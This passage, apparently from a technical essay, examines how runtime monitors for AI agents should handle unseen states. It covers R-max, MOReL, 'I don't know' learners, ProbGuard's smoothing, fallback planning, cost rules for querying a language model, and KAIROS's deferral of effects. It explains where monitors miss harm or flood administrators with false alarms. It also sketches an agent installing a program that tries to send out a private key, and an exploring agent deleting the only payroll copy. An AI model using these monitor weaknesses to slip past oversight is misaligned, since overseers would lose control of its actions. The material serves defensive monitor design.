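Dependency analysis sometimes returns "unknown", as it does when the agent proposes moving the payroll database to a new drive and nobody has described which drives the backup program covers. The monitor must still respond to the proposal, and its response in the absence of further information is its default verdict. It can treat the unseen state as safe and allow the action, treat it as dangerous and block the action, or treat it as unknown and pass it on for closer examination.

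### Two arguments from the same records

The usual argument for treating an unseen state as safe is that the records contain no harm in it. This supports "safe" only if the records would show any harm the state causes, which requires observations of that state. Suppose the server has been in some state 95 times without harm. If each visit had a 3.1 percent risk, 95 harmless visits in a row would occur only 5 percent of the time, so a much higher risk is implausible. An unseen state has no visits, so every risk from 0 to 100 percent fits the records equally well.

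A better argument for treating unseen states as safe is based on how earlier ones turned out. If the last 1,000 new folder arrangements were all harmless, the next one probably is too. But this is evidence only about new states of the same kind, so it doesn't show that the first database on a new type of drive is safe.

The argument for treating unseen states as dangerous assumes that all recorded operation was safe and that the records contain every safe state. The records can't contain every safe state, because 10,000 observations cover a tiny fraction of the 3⁴⁰ possible combinations of sharing settings. The record-low storage use, for example, is outside the records but harmless. The first assumption may also be false, since the records include the weeks when every employee could open the customer folder.

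A state's absence from the records is sometimes a sign of danger. The administrators may have kept databases off the new drive because they knew the backup did not cover it. But the drive may also be absent from the records because it arrived last week. The monitor would need information about why a state never occurred before it could infer anything from its absence.

A monitor can still be right to block a state that is probably harmless, if a miss would do far more damage than a false alarm. That decision rests on how much damage each error would do, so the monitor should not record the state as harmful just because it blocked it, or a guess would later be used as evidence.

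### R-max: unknown actions as opportunities

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It can't find the best actions without trying unfamiliar ones, so many algorithms make unfamiliar actions look attractive. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a formal justification for this practice, which textbooks had treated as a useful trick. Their algorithm works as follows:

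1. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state is "unknown". An unknown action earns the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious state where the agent earns Rmax forever.
2. The agent calculates the best plan for the next T steps in this model and follows it.
3. It records the reward and the next state after each action. Once it has K records of an action in a state, it marks that entry as known and replaces the fictitious outcome with the observed frequencies.
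4. It calculates a new plan from the updated model.

Suppose Rmax is 10 and the file-server agent has learned that removing duplicates earns 5 per step. If it has never moved a database to the new drive, its model predicts 10 per step for doing so. The agent therefore moves the database because it has no data on that action. This goes further than treating unseen states as safe, because the agent seeks them out.

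The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected average reward comes within 2ε of the best achievable by any policy that settles close to its long-run average within T steps. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states N, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The proof works because a plan that is best in the optimistic model either earns nearly the best possible reward or has a good chance of adding a record about something unknown.

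The number of records needed grows polynomially, but it can still be very large. The proof sets K to more than (4 · N · T · Rmax / ε)³. With 32 states (N), ten-step plans (T) and ε at a tenth of Rmax, each action in each state needs more than 2 trillion records before it counts as known.

More seriously for a safety monitor, the guarantee does not limit the harm done while the agent learns. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a starting state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. An agent without prior knowledge can discover this only by trying the other actions. They therefore measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state, and consider their results mainly interesting where the agent can reach every state from every other.

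Deleting the only copy of the payroll table breaks that condition. An agent that deleted it on its first day could still meet the guarantee, because its result is compared with the best one available from the worst state.

### MOReL: unknown actions as losses

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) keeps the division into known and unknown but reverses its consequences. It addresses offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. A planner that trusts a learned model tends to exploit the model's errors, because it seeks high predicted rewards even when the predictions are wrong.

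MOReL treats unknown actions as dangerous by adding an artificial state called HALT to the model. An action in a given state counts as known only if the designers can guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are within a distance α of the true ones. Every other action leads to HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. The agent then looks for the best plan in this pessimistic model.

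"Unknown" here means that the guarantee is missing. The payroll move therefore leads to HALT, even if the model's prediction for it is correct.

In return, the pessimistic model doesn't overstate the value of any plan by much. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward relative to one received a step earlier. If all rewards are between −Rmax and Rmax, κ equals Rmax and the model has the right starting states, it overstates a plan's value by at most

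2γ · Rmax · α / (1 − γ)²

With Rmax = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the limit is 1.8 on a scale from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, where events about a hundred steps ahead still matter, the limit is 198 on a scale from −100 to 100. The guarantee is then almost worthless, even though the model is just as accurate at each step.

Pessimism also has a price. Kidambi and colleagues show that the learned plan may fall short of the best one by

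2 · Rmax / (1 − γ) × the average of γ^H

where H is the number of steps before the best plan first uses an unknown action. With γ = 0.9, this is 2.4 if the unknown action comes after 20 steps, and 20, the whole scale, if it comes immediately. As the data set grows, the other errors disappear but this one can remain. If the only good way to free up space is to use the new drive, and no recorded run ever did, further records of the old routine won't help.

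With enough independent runs, the plan MOReL learns is very likely to be at least nearly as good as the behaviour that produced the data. MOReL matched or set the best known result in 12 of 20 standard combinations of task and data set, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

Later researchers have kept the basic rule but changed how they apply it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind and says that, in practice, "unknown" means an ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. This test relies on agreement between models instead of the guarantee, and the models can all be wrong together. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant that also learns the rewards and uses an easier-to-construct set of known actions. It contrasts MOReL's sharp division between known and unknown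 with MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward instead.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sends unknown actions to a final state, but gives that state a reward of 0 instead of a large penalty. This discourages unknown actions only if the alternatives earn a positive reward. If every step of a task loses a point, a planner would favor the final state because it stops the losses, so a default meant to be pessimistic would be optimistic.

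UNISafe counts an unreliable prediction as a failure. Like MOReL, it treats an unfamiliar state as dangerous without needing evidence that the state is harmful. MOReL gives known actions their ordinary reward, so it does not protect against a familiar harm that the reward leaves out, such as the loss of the log files.

In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, a robot treats its reward function as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. If they thought only of grass and dirt roads, the reward function is consistent with many different values for lava.

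Suppose the value of using the new drive could be −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely. The average is 0, so an agent that plans with averages would be indifferent. An agent that plans for the worst case would assume −10 and avoid the drive. The caution comes from the planning rule, which makes the agent cautious only if it considers a sufficiently bad value possible.

### "I don't know" as a required answer

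Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, separated what an agent knows from what it should do. They studied learners that receive a series of questions and must either answer each one correctly, to within ε, or reply "I don't know". One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure may not exceed δ. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the true answer, sometimes with random noise. The number of these replies must have a fixed upper limit, even if an opponent chooses the questions.

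The limit on "I don't know" answers depends on what the learner can assume. In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With 30 patrons there are about a billion possible groups, and a learner that only memorises the outcome for each group might have to output "I don't know" for every one.

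A better learner keeps a list of all 870 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. If all the remaining pairs predict the same outcome for tonight's group, it predicts that outcome. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and the actual outcome rules out at least one pair, so it gives this reply at most 869 times. The same method would work on a file server with 30 features where one unknown feature breaks the backup unless another compensates.

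This learner can answer correctly about groups it has never seen. An unseen state is therefore not always unknown, since the monitor may have a rule that lets it judge that state. For example, if an administrator has confirmed that the backup covers every drive on a list, and the new drive is on that list, the monitor can judge the payroll move without a default verdict.

Random outcomes make the standard harder to meet. The learner in Li and colleagues' proof outputs "I don't know" 738 times, observing an outcome each time, before it estimates the probability of harm in a single state to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Those observations are hardly acceptable if an outcome could be the loss of the payroll table.

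Never being wrong can also require a very large number of "I don't know" replies. Suppose a state is safe exactly when certain of its n features have the right values, but the monitor doesn't know which features matter. Li and colleagues compare two learners for rules like this. One guesses "false" (here, unsafe) whenever it is uncertain and makes at most n + 1 mistakes. The other must never be wrong and may have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). For n = 30, that is at most 31 mistakes compared with on the order of 33,000 "I don't know" replies.

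Here "false" means "not safe", so defaulting to "dangerous" works well. The cautious learner flags every state until someone confirms one as safe, and then requires all 30 features to match that state. Whenever someone clears another flagged state, the learner drops the features that differ. Every mistake is a false alarm, and correcting it removes at least one unnecessary requirement. But this works only if the rule for safety has this form and someone corrects the false alarms.

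*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that are allowed both some mistakes and some "I don't know" replies. A learner that may never say "I don't know" is judged only by its number of mistakes, while one that may make no mistakes falls under Li and colleagues' framework. Between these extremes, a learner can say "I don't know" less often by accepting some mistakes. A monitor that did this should accept only false alarms, since the harm from a missed threat could be irreversible.

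An agent that recognizes a state as unknown can respond in different ways. In Li and colleagues' first example, an agent looking for the cheapest route assumes that an unknown section costs nothing, so that it will try that section. MOReL would avoid the same section. A monitor that passes the case on for fresh reasoning can get an answer without taking the action.

### How a formula can choose the default

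A monitor's designers may choose a default without noticing. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns from recorded runs how often one abstract state follows another, and uses these probabilities to predict whether an agent will stay safe. It estimates the probability of a step from state s to state s′ as

P(s → s′) = (n(s → s′) + α) / (n(s) + k · α)

Here n(s → s′) is the number of recorded steps from s to s′, n(s) is the number of recorded steps out of s, and k is the number of valid successors, the states that the designers consider possible next. Wang and colleagues set the constant α to 1, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary recorded step from s to each valid successor and is known as Laplace smoothing.

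Suppose a state has five valid successors, one of which is unsafe. If the records contain no steps out of this state, the formula gives a risk of (0 + 1) / (0 + 5), or 20 percent, for the next step. If the agent has left the state 95 times without harm, the risk is (0 + 1) / (95 + 5), or 1 percent. Without smoothing, the first risk would be 0/0, which is undefined, and the second would be 0/95, or 0 percent.

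| Method | No recorded exits | 95 harmless exits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain frequencies | No value | 0% |
| Smoothing, α = 1, five successors | 20% | 1% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1, five successors | 20% | 0.1% |
| Smoothing, α = 1, one hundred successors | 1% | 0.5% |
| Range of risks that fit the records (95% confidence) | 0 to 100% | 0 to 3.1% |

The 20 percent contains no information about the server. With no records, α cancels out and the risk is 1/k, so making α smaller does not help. If the designers describe the harmless outcomes in more detail and list 99 instead of four, the risk falls to 1 percent. Recording 95 harmless exits with five successors gives the same figure, but from evidence rather than from how the designers divided up the outcomes.

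ProbGuard then intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 0.9, a 20 percent risk on the next step alone is enough to trigger an intervention. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard would intervene only if later steps added enough risk. The user's choice of threshold therefore decides, in effect, whether the monitor treats a state it has no data about as dangerous or safe.

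Plain frequencies also involve a hidden default. They treat any step that has never occurred as impossible, so a state with 95 recorded exits, all harmless, counts as certainly safe. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use them for self-driving cars because, with smoothing, the formal guarantee they wanted would need an impractical number of recorded runs. For a state with no recorded exits, the verdict depends on how the programmer handles the missing value. Replacing it with 0 allows the action, while an error that halts the program blocks it.

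ProbGuard's description leaves the treatment of unseen states partly open. The text defines the set of states as all combinations of the chosen features, but the algorithm includes only states that occur in the recorded runs. If a program follows the algorithm, a state that never occurred has no entry, and the formula gives it no risk. The 20 percent would then apply only to a state that occurred at the end of a run, with nothing recorded after it.

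A monitor can avoid these hidden choices by storing each probability with the number of records it is based on. It can then treat "1 percent from 95 exits" differently from "20 percent from none", and send the second case for fresh reasoning whatever the threshold is.

### Evidence that novelty and failure differ

Experiments on neural networks contradict both "familiar means safe" and "unfamiliar means dangerous". Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector and counted how many of the networks' errors it caught. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could make the detector flag all of those and nothing else. They combined each of three familiar image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar images and ran two networks on each combination, which gave 54 tests.

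In the 18 tests where the unfamiliar images showed new classes of objects, the median share of errors that occurred on unfamiliar images was below 93 percent. In most of these tests, more than 7 percent of the errors therefore occurred on familiar images, where even a perfect detector would miss them. The share was lower still when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred images or images an attacker had changed to mislead the network.

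Altered images also led to many false alarms. One network classified 93.7 percent of the original images correctly, and 80.4 percent after the first increase in brightness that Guérin and colleagues illustrate. A monitor that rejected all the brighter images would discard about four correct answers for every error. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell to 37.9 percent, so rejecting every image would make more sense. The brightness at which images should be rejected therefore depends on how often the network misclassifies them, not on how unusual they look.

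Guérin and colleagues also found that removing known errors improves the reference set. The network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. If a monitor accepts anything within the range of its reference data, a few such outliers can widen that range considerably. Removing misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of justified alarms stayed at 68 percent. On the file server, the designers should remove the weeks with the open customer folder from the reference set or label them as harmful.

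Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar mismatch with a simulated robot. OpenVLA is a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They ran it 100 times on five household tasks with ordinary images, and then repeated the runs with altered images:

| Images | Failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|
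| Ordinary | 43 |
| Partly covered by a black rectangle | 83 |
| Changed colours | 0 |

A novelty detector that flagged every change to the images would have raised an alarm in all 100 runs with changed colours, although none failed. It would also have missed all 43 failures with ordinary images. But the black rectangle made failures much more common, so novelty is sometimes a useful signal. Oddly, changed colours gave better results than ordinary images, and Mahato and Ren do not explain why. All runs used the same random seed, so the figures are not reliable estimates of how often OpenVLA fails.

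Mahato and Ren also trained a detector on the steps shortly before a failure, using the network's internal activity instead of the novelty of the image. On failed runs with the black rectangle, it distinguished steps close to the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. However, these runs had the same tasks and starting positions as the training runs. When they shifted the camera image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

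At the chosen threshold, the detector also raised 3.32 warnings per run with ordinary images. Some of these may have been justified, since ordinary runs often fail, but so many interruptions would make the detector hard to use. Detecting failure directly fits the monitor's purpose better than detecting novelty, but it requires examples of failure, which are usually scarce.

### What each mistake costs

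If the monitor wrongly treats the payroll move as safe, nobody may notice the mistake until the new drive fails and the company has no recent copy. By then, the monitor may have added the new state to its reference set as harmless, so it would allow the same move for a second database.

Wrongly treating unseen states as dangerous does damage more gradually. In household tasks, for example, ProbGuard's strictest setting reduced the share of tasks completed from 59 to 10 percent. For the file server, the earlier estimate was that 14.4 percent of the states in a new run are unseen. If the company has 20 runs a day with 100 steps each, the monitor would stop the agent 288 times a day. An administrator who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than nine hours a day.

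If one in 1,001 of these states were harmful, the administrator would see a true alarm about every three and a half days, after roughly a thousand false ones. The administrator would probably start approving alarms without reading them. Unseen states would then be treated as safe in practice, even though the monitor is set to treat them as dangerous.

A monitor that blocks every unseen state also never learns which ones are safe. A blocked state does not occur, so it never enters the reference set, and the monitor blocks it again the next time it is predicted. The cautious learner in Li and colleagues' example avoids this because someone tells it about each false alarm. R-max avoids it by trying the action, which is acceptable only if the agent can undo the result.

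Treating an unseen state as unknown avoids both problems if the closer examination produces a verdict that the monitor can store. But the examination takes time, and the system may not be safe while it waits.

### When stopping is unsafe

Blocking an action is safe only if the system can safely stay in its current state. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that controls a car. If the car is approaching an obstacle at high speed, a guardrail (the paper's term for this kind of monitor) can cause a crash by refusing the agent's steering command.

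In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) show that an emergency plan can be dangerous too. Their example is a delivery drone that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images. When a monitor flags the images as too unfamiliar, the drone needs a fallback such as landing, which could be dangerous if the drone is above trees or a busy road.

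One solution is to prepare the fallback in advance. A recovery set is a group of safe states in which the system can remain indefinitely under a simple policy, despite any disturbance within known limits. The policy may use only measurements that stay reliable when the neural network fails. For a drone, the states with zero altitude and speed form such a set, and the policy is to do nothing.

At every step, the controller plans an ordinary route and a fallback route that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It changes the ordinary route only as much as needed to keep a fallback available. The drone might therefore fly around a wide road if crossing it would take the drone too far from a field to reach one in time. When the monitor raises an alarm, the drone already has a safe landing route.

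Sinha and colleagues guarantee that the whole system stays within its safety limits with a chosen probability for a limited time. The guarantee assumes that the designers know how the system moves and that the remaining measurements are accurate. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Its network had learned from images taken on clear mornings. In all 20 runs they show without the fallback, the aircraft left the runway when it started to rain. The method kept the aircraft safe and raised few unnecessary alarms.

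A half-finished database migration is in a similar position to a drone in flight. Suppose the agent is moving the payroll database to a new format in four steps:

1. It makes the old database read-only.
2. It copies the tables to the new database.
3. It connects the payroll program to the new database.
4. It allows edits again.

If the monitor detects an unfamiliar state before the first step, it can block the migration. If it stops the agent after the second step, the finance office has a complete table but can't correct it before payday. If it stops the agent halfway through the third step, some parts of the payroll program may read from the old database and others from the new one. Freezing the server in either of these later states could affect the payroll more than finishing the migration would.

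The recovery set here contains the states in which exactly one complete database accepts edits and the whole payroll program uses it. Before the first step, the monitor should check that the agent can return to such a state from every point in the migration. It should also check whether returning depends on anything that might be in doubt. If the only copy of the old database is on the unfamiliar drive, an alarm about that drive also puts the fallback in doubt.

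Pandya and colleagues' guardrail learns how to recover instead of using a fixed plan. Like UNISafe, it scores each action by the smallest safety margin that will follow if the agent then does its best to avoid failure, and it replaces any action whose score is not positive with the highest-scoring one. The designers define the margin as the distance to failure in the real world, such as the amount by which a bank balance exceeds a month's living costs.

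A monitor can score refusal in the same way. Halfway through the migration, stopping might score −2, continuing −0.5 and returning to the old database +1. The monitor should then reject both the agent's next step and stopping, because returning to the old database scores higher than either.

Pandya and colleagues tested this guardrail in simulated driving, online trading and driver assistance. They report that it identified unsafe behaviour more accurately than existing guardrails without reducing task performance, and that it worked with several language models. But the guardrail learns both its alarms and its recovery actions from simulated experience, so an unfamiliar state can make both unreliable at once, whereas Sinha and colleagues' fallback does not use the doubtful component.

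For the migration, a tested script that restores the old database is therefore a better fallback than a plan the agent or monitor produces after the alarm. If no such script exists, the monitor should block the migration before the first step, while the old database still works and blocking causes only a delay.

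## When an unfamiliar state is sent for fresh reasoning

A monitor that treats an unseen state as unknown sends it for fresh reasoning, a slower examination by a language model, a verifier or a person. This takes time and money and may give the wrong answer, so the monitor needs a rule for when to request it.

### The cheapest response

Let p be the probability that an action does harm, and H the cost of that harm. Blocking a harmless action costs B, and each examination costs r. The reasoner, meaning whoever or whatever examines the state, misses a share m of the harmful states and flags a share f of the harmless ones. The expected costs are:

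- allow: pH
- block: (1 − p)B
- reason: r + pmH + (1 − p)fB

Suppose losing the payroll table would cost the company $10,000, a needless block costs $10 of an administrator's time, and a query to a language model costs 5 cents. Also suppose the model misses 10 percent of harmful states and flags 5 percent of harmless ones.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.56 |
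| 0.001 | $10.00 | $9.99 | $1.55 |
| 0.02 | $200.00 | $9.80 | $20.54 |

Reasoning is the cheapest response when p lies between these two limits:

lower limit = (r + fB) / ((1 − m)H + fB) = 0.55 / 9,000.5 ≈ 0.00006

upper limit = ((1 − f)B − r) / (mH + (1 − f)B) = 9.45 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.0094

Outside these limits, the reasoner's answer should not change what the monitor does. At p = 0.02, a "harmless" answer lowers the probability of harm only to 0.0021. Allowing the action would still cost $21 on average, so the monitor should block it anyway. At p = 0.00005, a "harmful" answer raises the probability to 0.0009, and allowing the action is still slightly cheaper than blocking it.

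The price of the query matters little here, because false alarms cost 50 cents per harmless state, ten times as much as the query. A much more expensive reasoner could be worthwhile at some value of p, as long as it costs less than (1 − m − f) · BH / (B + H), or $8.49.

Dependency analysis helps to set H. If the state can't affect any protected variable, H is zero and the monitor should allow the action. If the worst possible loss is an old video worth $100, the limits become 0.6 and 48 percent. The monitor would then allow the action without a query at p = 0.001, whereas the same probability of losing the payroll table would justify a query.

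### When nobody knows the probability

The rule needs a value for p, but a novel state has no records to estimate it from. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case costs are $10,000 for allowing, $10 for blocking and about $1,000 for reasoning. A monitor that minimized the worst-case cost would therefore block every such state without sending it for reasoning.

Harmless visits to the state narrow the range of plausible risks slowly. After 95 of them, risks of up to 3.1 percent remain plausible, and reasoning could still cost $31.50. Reasoning has the lowest worst-case cost only once the top of the range falls below about 0.95 percent, which takes about 316 harmless visits. Allowing the action without a query would take about 49,000 harmless visits.

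The monitor can do better if it has data on how similar unseen states turned out. If one in 1,001 was harmful, p is about 0.001, and reasoning costs $1.55, compared with about $10 for either alternative. The estimate can be rough, because reasoning remains cheapest even if the true probability is 16 times lower or 9 times higher. But the first database on a new type of drive may have no similar predecessors from which to estimate p.

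A more reliable reasoner helps even then. If it can read the backup program's list of drives and therefore misses only one harmful state in 1,000, the upper limit rises from 0.94 percent to 48 percent. Even if harm were certain, reasoning would cost only $10.05, about as much as a needless block. When a state's risk is completely unknown, the monitor should therefore trigger a check of the facts, because a language model's general assessment is too unreliable to justify allowing the action.

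### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, introduced a two-stage monitor for robots that can't stop and wait for an answer. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, an embedding model turns each recorded observation from normal operation into a vector. The monitor stores these vectors in a cache.
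2. At each step, the monitor embeds the current observation and compares it with the cache. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the highest cosine similarity to any stored vector, with the sign reversed. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
3. The observation counts as an anomaly if its score exceeds a threshold that 95 percent of the recorded observations stay within. To set this threshold, the designers compare each recorded observation with all the others, because it would match itself perfectly.
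4. An anomaly triggers a query to a larger language model, which receives a description of the scene. It chooses between continuing the task and one of several prepared interventions, such as landing in a field.
5. The robot carries out the choice.

The language model may need up to K time steps to answer. To keep the interventions available for that long, the controller constantly plans one route for the task and several recovery routes. The recovery routes are identical for the first K steps, then separate towards different destinations. The task route must share their first step. After an alarm, the robot can therefore keep moving without ruling out any of the destinations offered to the language model, though in practice it usually slows down.

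If such a plan exists at the start, and the robot moves as the planner's model predicts, the robot always stays within its physical limits and has at least one intervention available. It reaches the chosen destination within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the length of the plan. This does not guarantee that the language model chooses the right destination.

In 500 simulated deliveries using this method, the drone reached the landing area chosen by the language model every time. It did so 23 percent of the time with the group's 2023 method, which prepares a fallback but doesn't account for the delay, and 15 percent of the time with a planner that started looking for a recovery route only after detecting the danger.

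Sinha and colleagues also tested the slow stage separately, on written descriptions of unusual scenes around an air taxi. The language models had to distinguish dangerous anomalies, such as a fighter jet, from harmless ones, such as a plane on a known flight path. The last column below applies the file server's costs to the measured error rates:

| Reasoner | Misses | False alarms | Reasoning is cheapest for p between |
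|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 48% | 46% | 0.09% and 0.11% |
| GPT-3.5, immediate answer | 3% | 54% | 0.06% and 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 18% | 28% | 0.03% and 0.40% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 35% | 6% | 0.01% and 0.27% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 11% | 10% | 0.01% and 0.81% |

Llama 2 was close to guessing, so there is almost no probability at which asking it would be worthwhile. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate overall, but it took 18.9 seconds on average when the researchers queried it from the drone's computer. In the simulated deliveries, the drone planned 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the real drone, the researchers used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds. The perfect recovery rate and the best accuracy therefore come from separate experiments, and a drone would have to plan more than 19 seconds ahead to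 achieve both.

The fast stage took about 0.05 seconds, including the time to identify objects in the camera image. Once the cache covered enough kinds of objects, this stage also distinguished normal from unusual scenes better than GPT-4 did, and the variety of objects in the cache mattered more than the number of records.

One version of the detector embedded the images directly instead of descriptions of them, and its false-alarm rate in simulated driving was 5 percent. The rate rose to 57 percent when the cache contained only routes on which no anomalous object ever appeared. With that cache, the detector reacted to the unfamiliar look of a street even when nothing unusual was happening there. Similarly, a file-server monitor that had recorded only the accounting department's folders might send almost everything in the design department for examination.

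The slow stage can correct such alarms, but doing so requires querying the language model. On the real drone, a keyboard lying on the ground set off the fast detector, and the language model correctly chose to continue the landing. When another drone occupied the landing site, the model diverted the landing drone to an alternative site.

### Measured delays

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six monitors on simulated household robots. They measured the monitor's own processing time per task, and the total running time relative to a robot without a monitor. The figures are for harmless tasks:

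| Monitor | How it decides | Processing time per task | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | Trained classifiers | 0.12 to 0.60 s | 0.96 to 1.15 |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts rules to the scene | 7.59 s | 2.77 |
| MADRA | Several language-model agents debate | 9.72 s | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 4.45 |

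The monitor wrongly stops some tasks early, which lowers the average relative time, so a value below 1 does not mean that the monitor speeds up the robot's work.

More reasoning did not guarantee fewer false alarms. RoboSafe wrongly stopped 91 percent of the harmless tasks, compared with 3.4 percent for AgentSpec. Under the cost rule, a 91 percent false-alarm rate would make reasoning almost as bad as blocking everything, even if the queries were free.

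Software monitors show a similar gap in speed. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor that applies 170 rules to each command and can then query a language model. On 300 test actions, the rules alone took about 2 milliseconds, missed 5.4 percent of the dangerous actions and flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones. When the monitor also queried the language model about everything the rules had not blocked, misses fell to 0.8 percent, but false alarms rose to 9 percent and the median time rose to about 1.5 seconds.

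Overall accuracy fell from 95 to 88 percent, but this figure gives equal weight to a needless warning and a destroyed database. When errors are weighted by their consequences for the file server, the extra queries are worthwhile if more than about one action in 640 is harmful. In a small pilot, Yang queried the language model only when the rules gave an uncertain result. This kept about 80 percent of the reduction in misses and caused only about 30 percent of the additional false alarms.

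The file server has 2,000 agent steps a day, and about 288 of them lead to unseen states. At 1.5 seconds per query, examining every step would take 50 minutes a day, while examining only the unseen states would take about 7. But examining only unseen states would miss familiar states that are dangerous, such as the open customer folder, unless a rule on protected variables also checked them.

### Preparing before the alarm

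A robot can do some of the slow reasoning before it needs the answer. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, developed this approach in a system called FORTRESS. While the robot is working normally, or before it starts, FORTRESS prepares:

- **Places to go.** A model that interprets images looks for places that match a written strategy, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". FORTRESS stores their coordinates.
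- **Kinds of failure.** A language model lists general dangers in the surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
- **Danger thresholds.** FORTRESS measures how close the descriptions of known safe scenes are to each danger in an embedding space. It then sets a threshold for each danger that nearly all the safe scenes stay outside.

On a drone's computer, each of these queries and calibrations took about 4 to 16 seconds. When a separate monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS only has to compare the surroundings with the stored dangers (0.011 seconds) and plan a route that avoids every place resembling one of them (1.28 seconds). If no safe route to the first destination exists, FORTRESS tries another destination.

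Fresh reasoning can catch dangerous combinations of familiar things. A person and a ladder were each safe for a four-legged robot on a building site, but FORTRESS identified a person on a ladder as an injury risk.

Ganai and colleagues compared these stored checks with asking a language model at the moment of the alarm. FORTRESS reached balanced accuracies of at best 0.97 for boats, 0.90 for road vehicles and 0.90 for the four-legged robot, while the best language model in each test scored 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87. But each FORTRESS result came from a different embedding model, and the one that did best on boats scored only 0.73 on the robot's data. Averaged over the three tests, that model scored 0.86 and the language model o3-mini scored 0.84, so a designer who had to choose one embedding model beforehand should expect a smaller gain in accuracy. The gain in speed is clearer, since the language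 models took 0.5 to 3.2 seconds for the same judgement.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe route to a roof in more than 90 percent of cases. A planner based on the two-stage monitor from 2024 chose dangerous routes more often because it checked the path to its fallback only for collisions. Another planner avoided every object it detected, safe or not, and often found no route at all.

The file server's monitor could prepare in the same way by listing dangers such as "database outside the backup" and testing a script that restores the old database. Comparing text could then flag the payroll move, but only if the description of the predicted state includes the backup's list of drives. FORTRESS also depends on people to write its general fallback strategies, and it can't detect a danger unlike any on its list.

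### Holding effects until the verdict

A drone keeps moving while the language model is working, but a file server can often leave a change pending. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built a monitor that does this. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose only connections to the outside go through the monitor. For each effect, such as a changed file or a network request, the monitor has three options:

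1. It refuses the effect if an explicit rule forbids it.
2. It releases the effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the recipient may receive the data.
3. It defers every other effect until a separate language model, or a person, decides.

Kairos writes a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can see. It holds a deferred network request and gives the agent a stand-in reply so the agent can continue. Kairos also defers any later effects that depend on a deferred one. If the verdict is favourable, it applies the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards them and tells the agent.

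Waiting can also produce evidence that a monitor would lack if it had to decide immediately. In one example, an agent follows a guide from the internet and installs a small program that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such programs, so Kairos defers the change. When the agent then saves its work, the program runs in the copy and tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks the request, and the attempt gives the language model good reason to discard the program.

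There are some effects that Kairos can't hold:

| Effect | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a folder or editing a file | Yes | The change exists only in the agent's copy. |
| Sending a report to a vendor | Yes, before it leaves | The agent needs only a confirmation, which the monitor can imitate. |
| Fetching current tax rates from a website | No | The agent needs the real answer, so the monitor must decide before sending the request. |
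| An email that has already left | No | The monitor can't recall it. |

The agent's memory is another exception. Kairos can delete a held file, but the agent may still remember creating it or have planned its next steps around a stand-in reply. The monitor therefore has to tell the agent which effects never happened.

While the payroll move is on hold, the nightly backup still saves the original database, so the data are safe. But like Tether's disposable copy, the held copy can't show whether a backup on the new drive would work. If the finance office edits the original table in the meantime, applying the agent's older copy could erase the edit, so the monitor should check for edits before it applies the copy.

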